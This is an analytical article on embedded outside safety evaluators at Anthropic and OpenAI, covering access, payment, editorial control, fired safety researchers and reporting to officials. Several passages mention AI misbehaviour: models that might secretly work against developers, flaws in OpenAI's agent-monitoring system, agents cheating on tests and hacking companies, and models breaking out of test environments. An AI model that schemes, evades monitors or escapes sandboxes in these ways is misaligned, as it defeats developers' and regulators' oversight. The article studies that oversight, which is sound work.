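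Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, although it thinks funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Together, that averages at least $400 million a year, more than four times the reported budget of Britain's AISI. Officials may therefore find it hard to check the work of evaluators who have much more money than the government's own testers.

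Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A damning report on Anthropic's models could hurt that joint business, even if Accenture's fee for the evaluation is the same whatever it finds.

Anthropic presents Accenture's commercial experience as an advantage because the consultancy knows how companies use AI. That knowledge should help evaluators spot problems customers will run into, but it seems less useful for judging whether a model is deceiving its developers during training.

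The partnership isn't exclusive. Anthropic plans to bring in other evaluators, and Accenture plans to work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. This could make each side less dependent on the other. It isn't publicly clear when Anthropic could end the partnership, or whether Accenture could still publish its findings afterwards.

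### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train.

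OpenAI chose all four. The other terms vary:

| Evaluator | Access | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty (Anthropic) | Comparable to an employee's, with details unsettled in September | Anthropic pays | Unsettled in September |
| Apollo (OpenAI) | Six people for four months, with agreed models, periods and staff | Not reported | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
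| METR (OpenAI) | Saved versions of the model and records from one training run | METR says it accepts none for its risk assessments | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce (OpenAI) | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Not reported | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Goodfire (OpenAI) | Internal workings of models during training | Not reported | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

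News coverage of the agreements doesn't mention what would happen if OpenAI wanted to end an assessment early.

Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. OpenAI can withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because the information looks bad. Apollo can interview only employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest others. If any other employee contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

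The choice of interviewees matters a lot when only a few people know about a problem. Suppose 100 people worked on a training run and five of them noticed something worrying. An evaluator who interviewed 20 of the 100 at random would have a 68% chance of including at least one of the five. If OpenAI instead approved 20 senior people for interviews and the five were all junior, the chance would be zero, even if nobody meant to hide anything.

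Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it may also keep much of what evaluators learn informally inside a company from reaching officials.

METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. In that proposal, METR wrote that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

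Goodfire's role seems closer to that of a contractor. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator would be in an awkward position if the company it was assessing might make another offer.

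### How far short of the pledge

Critics say these terms are not what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. An ordinary employee can ask colleagues what they are worried about without permission.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, doesn't consider the assessments truly independent.

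OpenAI also seems to be measuring itself against its commitments under the White House accord rather than Altman's pledge. It described the agreements as support for those commitments, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI didn't mention the pledge. He welcomes the programme as a voluntary step with credible partners, but doesn't think it gives evaluators the same access as an employee.

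By that standard, OpenAI has so far delivered less than it promised. Anthropic has promised more, but observers don't yet have detailed terms to compare with its promise.

### Who controls the report

In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Its two sources said both companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October, less than a month after Amodei's essay. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

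The companies worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to a rival. The concern is reasonable, but information that would help a competitor can also be what an official needs to judge a model's risk. Proposed safeguards included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Employees might speak less freely to an evaluator while a colleague was watching, and an evaluator who saw only one company would have less to compare it with.

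Anthropic replied that the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides established a working relationship. Under this policy, new evaluators, who may be the most independent, start with the least editorial freedom and gain more as the company they judge gets to know them. Anthropic hasn't made clear which rule applies to Faculty.

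OpenAI said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. It said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It had taken more control earlier in the year, when, according to METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve that report.

The strongest evidence that access can influence what evaluators write comes from METR and Redwood themselves. They changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, they removed nothing important to their conclusions, and they stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped their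 decisions about drafting, editing and redacting.

The evaluators' motive was public-spirited, since a report that frightened off every developer could leave the world with less information about the next incident. They also didn't need to be friends with OpenAI's staff to have this motive. But an official who read the report would have judged the danger partly from its tone and emphasis, and couldn't know how it would have read if the evaluators hadn't worried about future access.

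### Three dismissals

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

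Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. In a post printed in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He wrote that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

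OpenAI disputes this. It said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they described in their public letter. It did not fire them for raising safety concerns or speaking out, according to its statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

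The public can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and the researchers say they never received any. Both accounts may be partly true. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. An employee could break a rule while trying to help an evaluator, especially if the company hadn't made clear what the evaluator was allowed to know.

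Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make other employees more careful. In their letter, the three researchers warned that OpenAI's communication about their dismissals was discouraging former colleagues from speaking openly, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI when an unapproved employee gets in touch, which could have a similar effect. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened so far, and METR was one of the four assessors in November.

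### Money and friendship

More than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter in September asking for "meaningfully independent" embedded evaluators, and the number of signatories later passed 200. They wanted evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation. They also set three minimum conditions. AI companies shouldn't own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator shouldn't do other significant business with them, and its pay shouldn't depend on what it finds.

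Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the second condition. A developer could pay an evaluator a fixed fee without breaking any of the three conditions, but the evaluator might still want the developer to hire it again, as the auditors in Gujarat did before the reform.

METR meets a stricter standard on payment than the letter's. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it doesn't accept compensation for its risk assessments, although companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. METR also says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

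Access may matter more to METR than money would. Its website labels each evaluation as done either in partnership with the developer or without the developer's involvement. All the listed evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models between 2023 and September 2026 were partnerships, and the only models evaluated without the developer's involvement were Chinese ones from DeepSeek and Qwen. METR's September 2026 summary on Claude Opus 5.5 came from an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

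Disclosing these terms is good practice, because officials can then take them into account. It doesn't tell them which words Anthropic changed.

Social independence is harder to establish than financial independence. Critics including David Sacks, the former White House adviser who accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Refusing payment doesn't remove personal ties. Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, but that rule doesn't cover friendships.

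These ties could bias METR, but they don't show that it has been lenient towards Anthropic. Its critical work on OpenAI doesn't rule out leniency, since OpenAI is Anthropic's rival. It would be more informative to compare how METR treats similar behaviour at the two companies. Readers may eventually be able to do this, because METR has also been investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models broke out of test environments.

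*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay by a critic at the campaign group ControlAI, argues more broadly that evaluators are not independent of AI companies and that their work shifts the burden of proof away from those companies. If officials allow a release unless an evaluator finds a serious problem, even a brief review with restricted access can count in the developer's favour. Evaluators can reduce this danger by listing what they couldn't check, as Apollo plans to do.

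Paying evaluators from a shared fund would address the financial part of the problem, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into one. In June, Anthropic itself proposed a law barring evaluators from having financial ties to the developer. A rating and assignment system would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient evaluator, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture has neither safeguard, although the company might reply that it couldn't wait for a system that doesn't exist yet.

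### What reaches officials

The public can learn much less than the company does from an outside evaluation. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a trial from 21 July to 11 August, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

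News coverage mentions no fuller version for governments. If there wasn't one, officials had the same summary as everyone else, and only OpenAI and the evaluators knew the details. Apollo's terms are better in this respect because they let it explain how redactions affect its conclusions, so an official would at least know that some evidence is missing.

Officials in Europe have a stronger position on paper. The EU's Code requires signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, as MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes, and the AI Office can ask developers for more documents. In the United States, outsiders can't tell whether evaluators' reports play any part in federal reviews of new models, because the framework for those reviews was still secret in September. That month, a coalition asked the White House to release it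 in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

Evaluators have clearly influenced at least one company. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards that were found in the summer trial, though METR and Redwood hadn't verified the repairs. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent evaluations as a supplement to the company's own.

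A government decision that changed is much harder to find. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), issued on 3 September by the sponsors of three state AI laws, cited recent reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies. METR and Redwood had published their Hugging Face report about a week earlier. But these legislators had already sponsored some of the country's strictest AI laws, so the reports may only have confirmed what they thought.

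California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". ITPro's account doesn't connect the lawsuit to any evaluator's findings.

No official is publicly known to have delayed a model, attached a condition or dropped an objection because of an embedded evaluator's report. The November assessments have had little time to lead to such a decision. Apollo's assessment will last four months, so it can't finish before March 2027.
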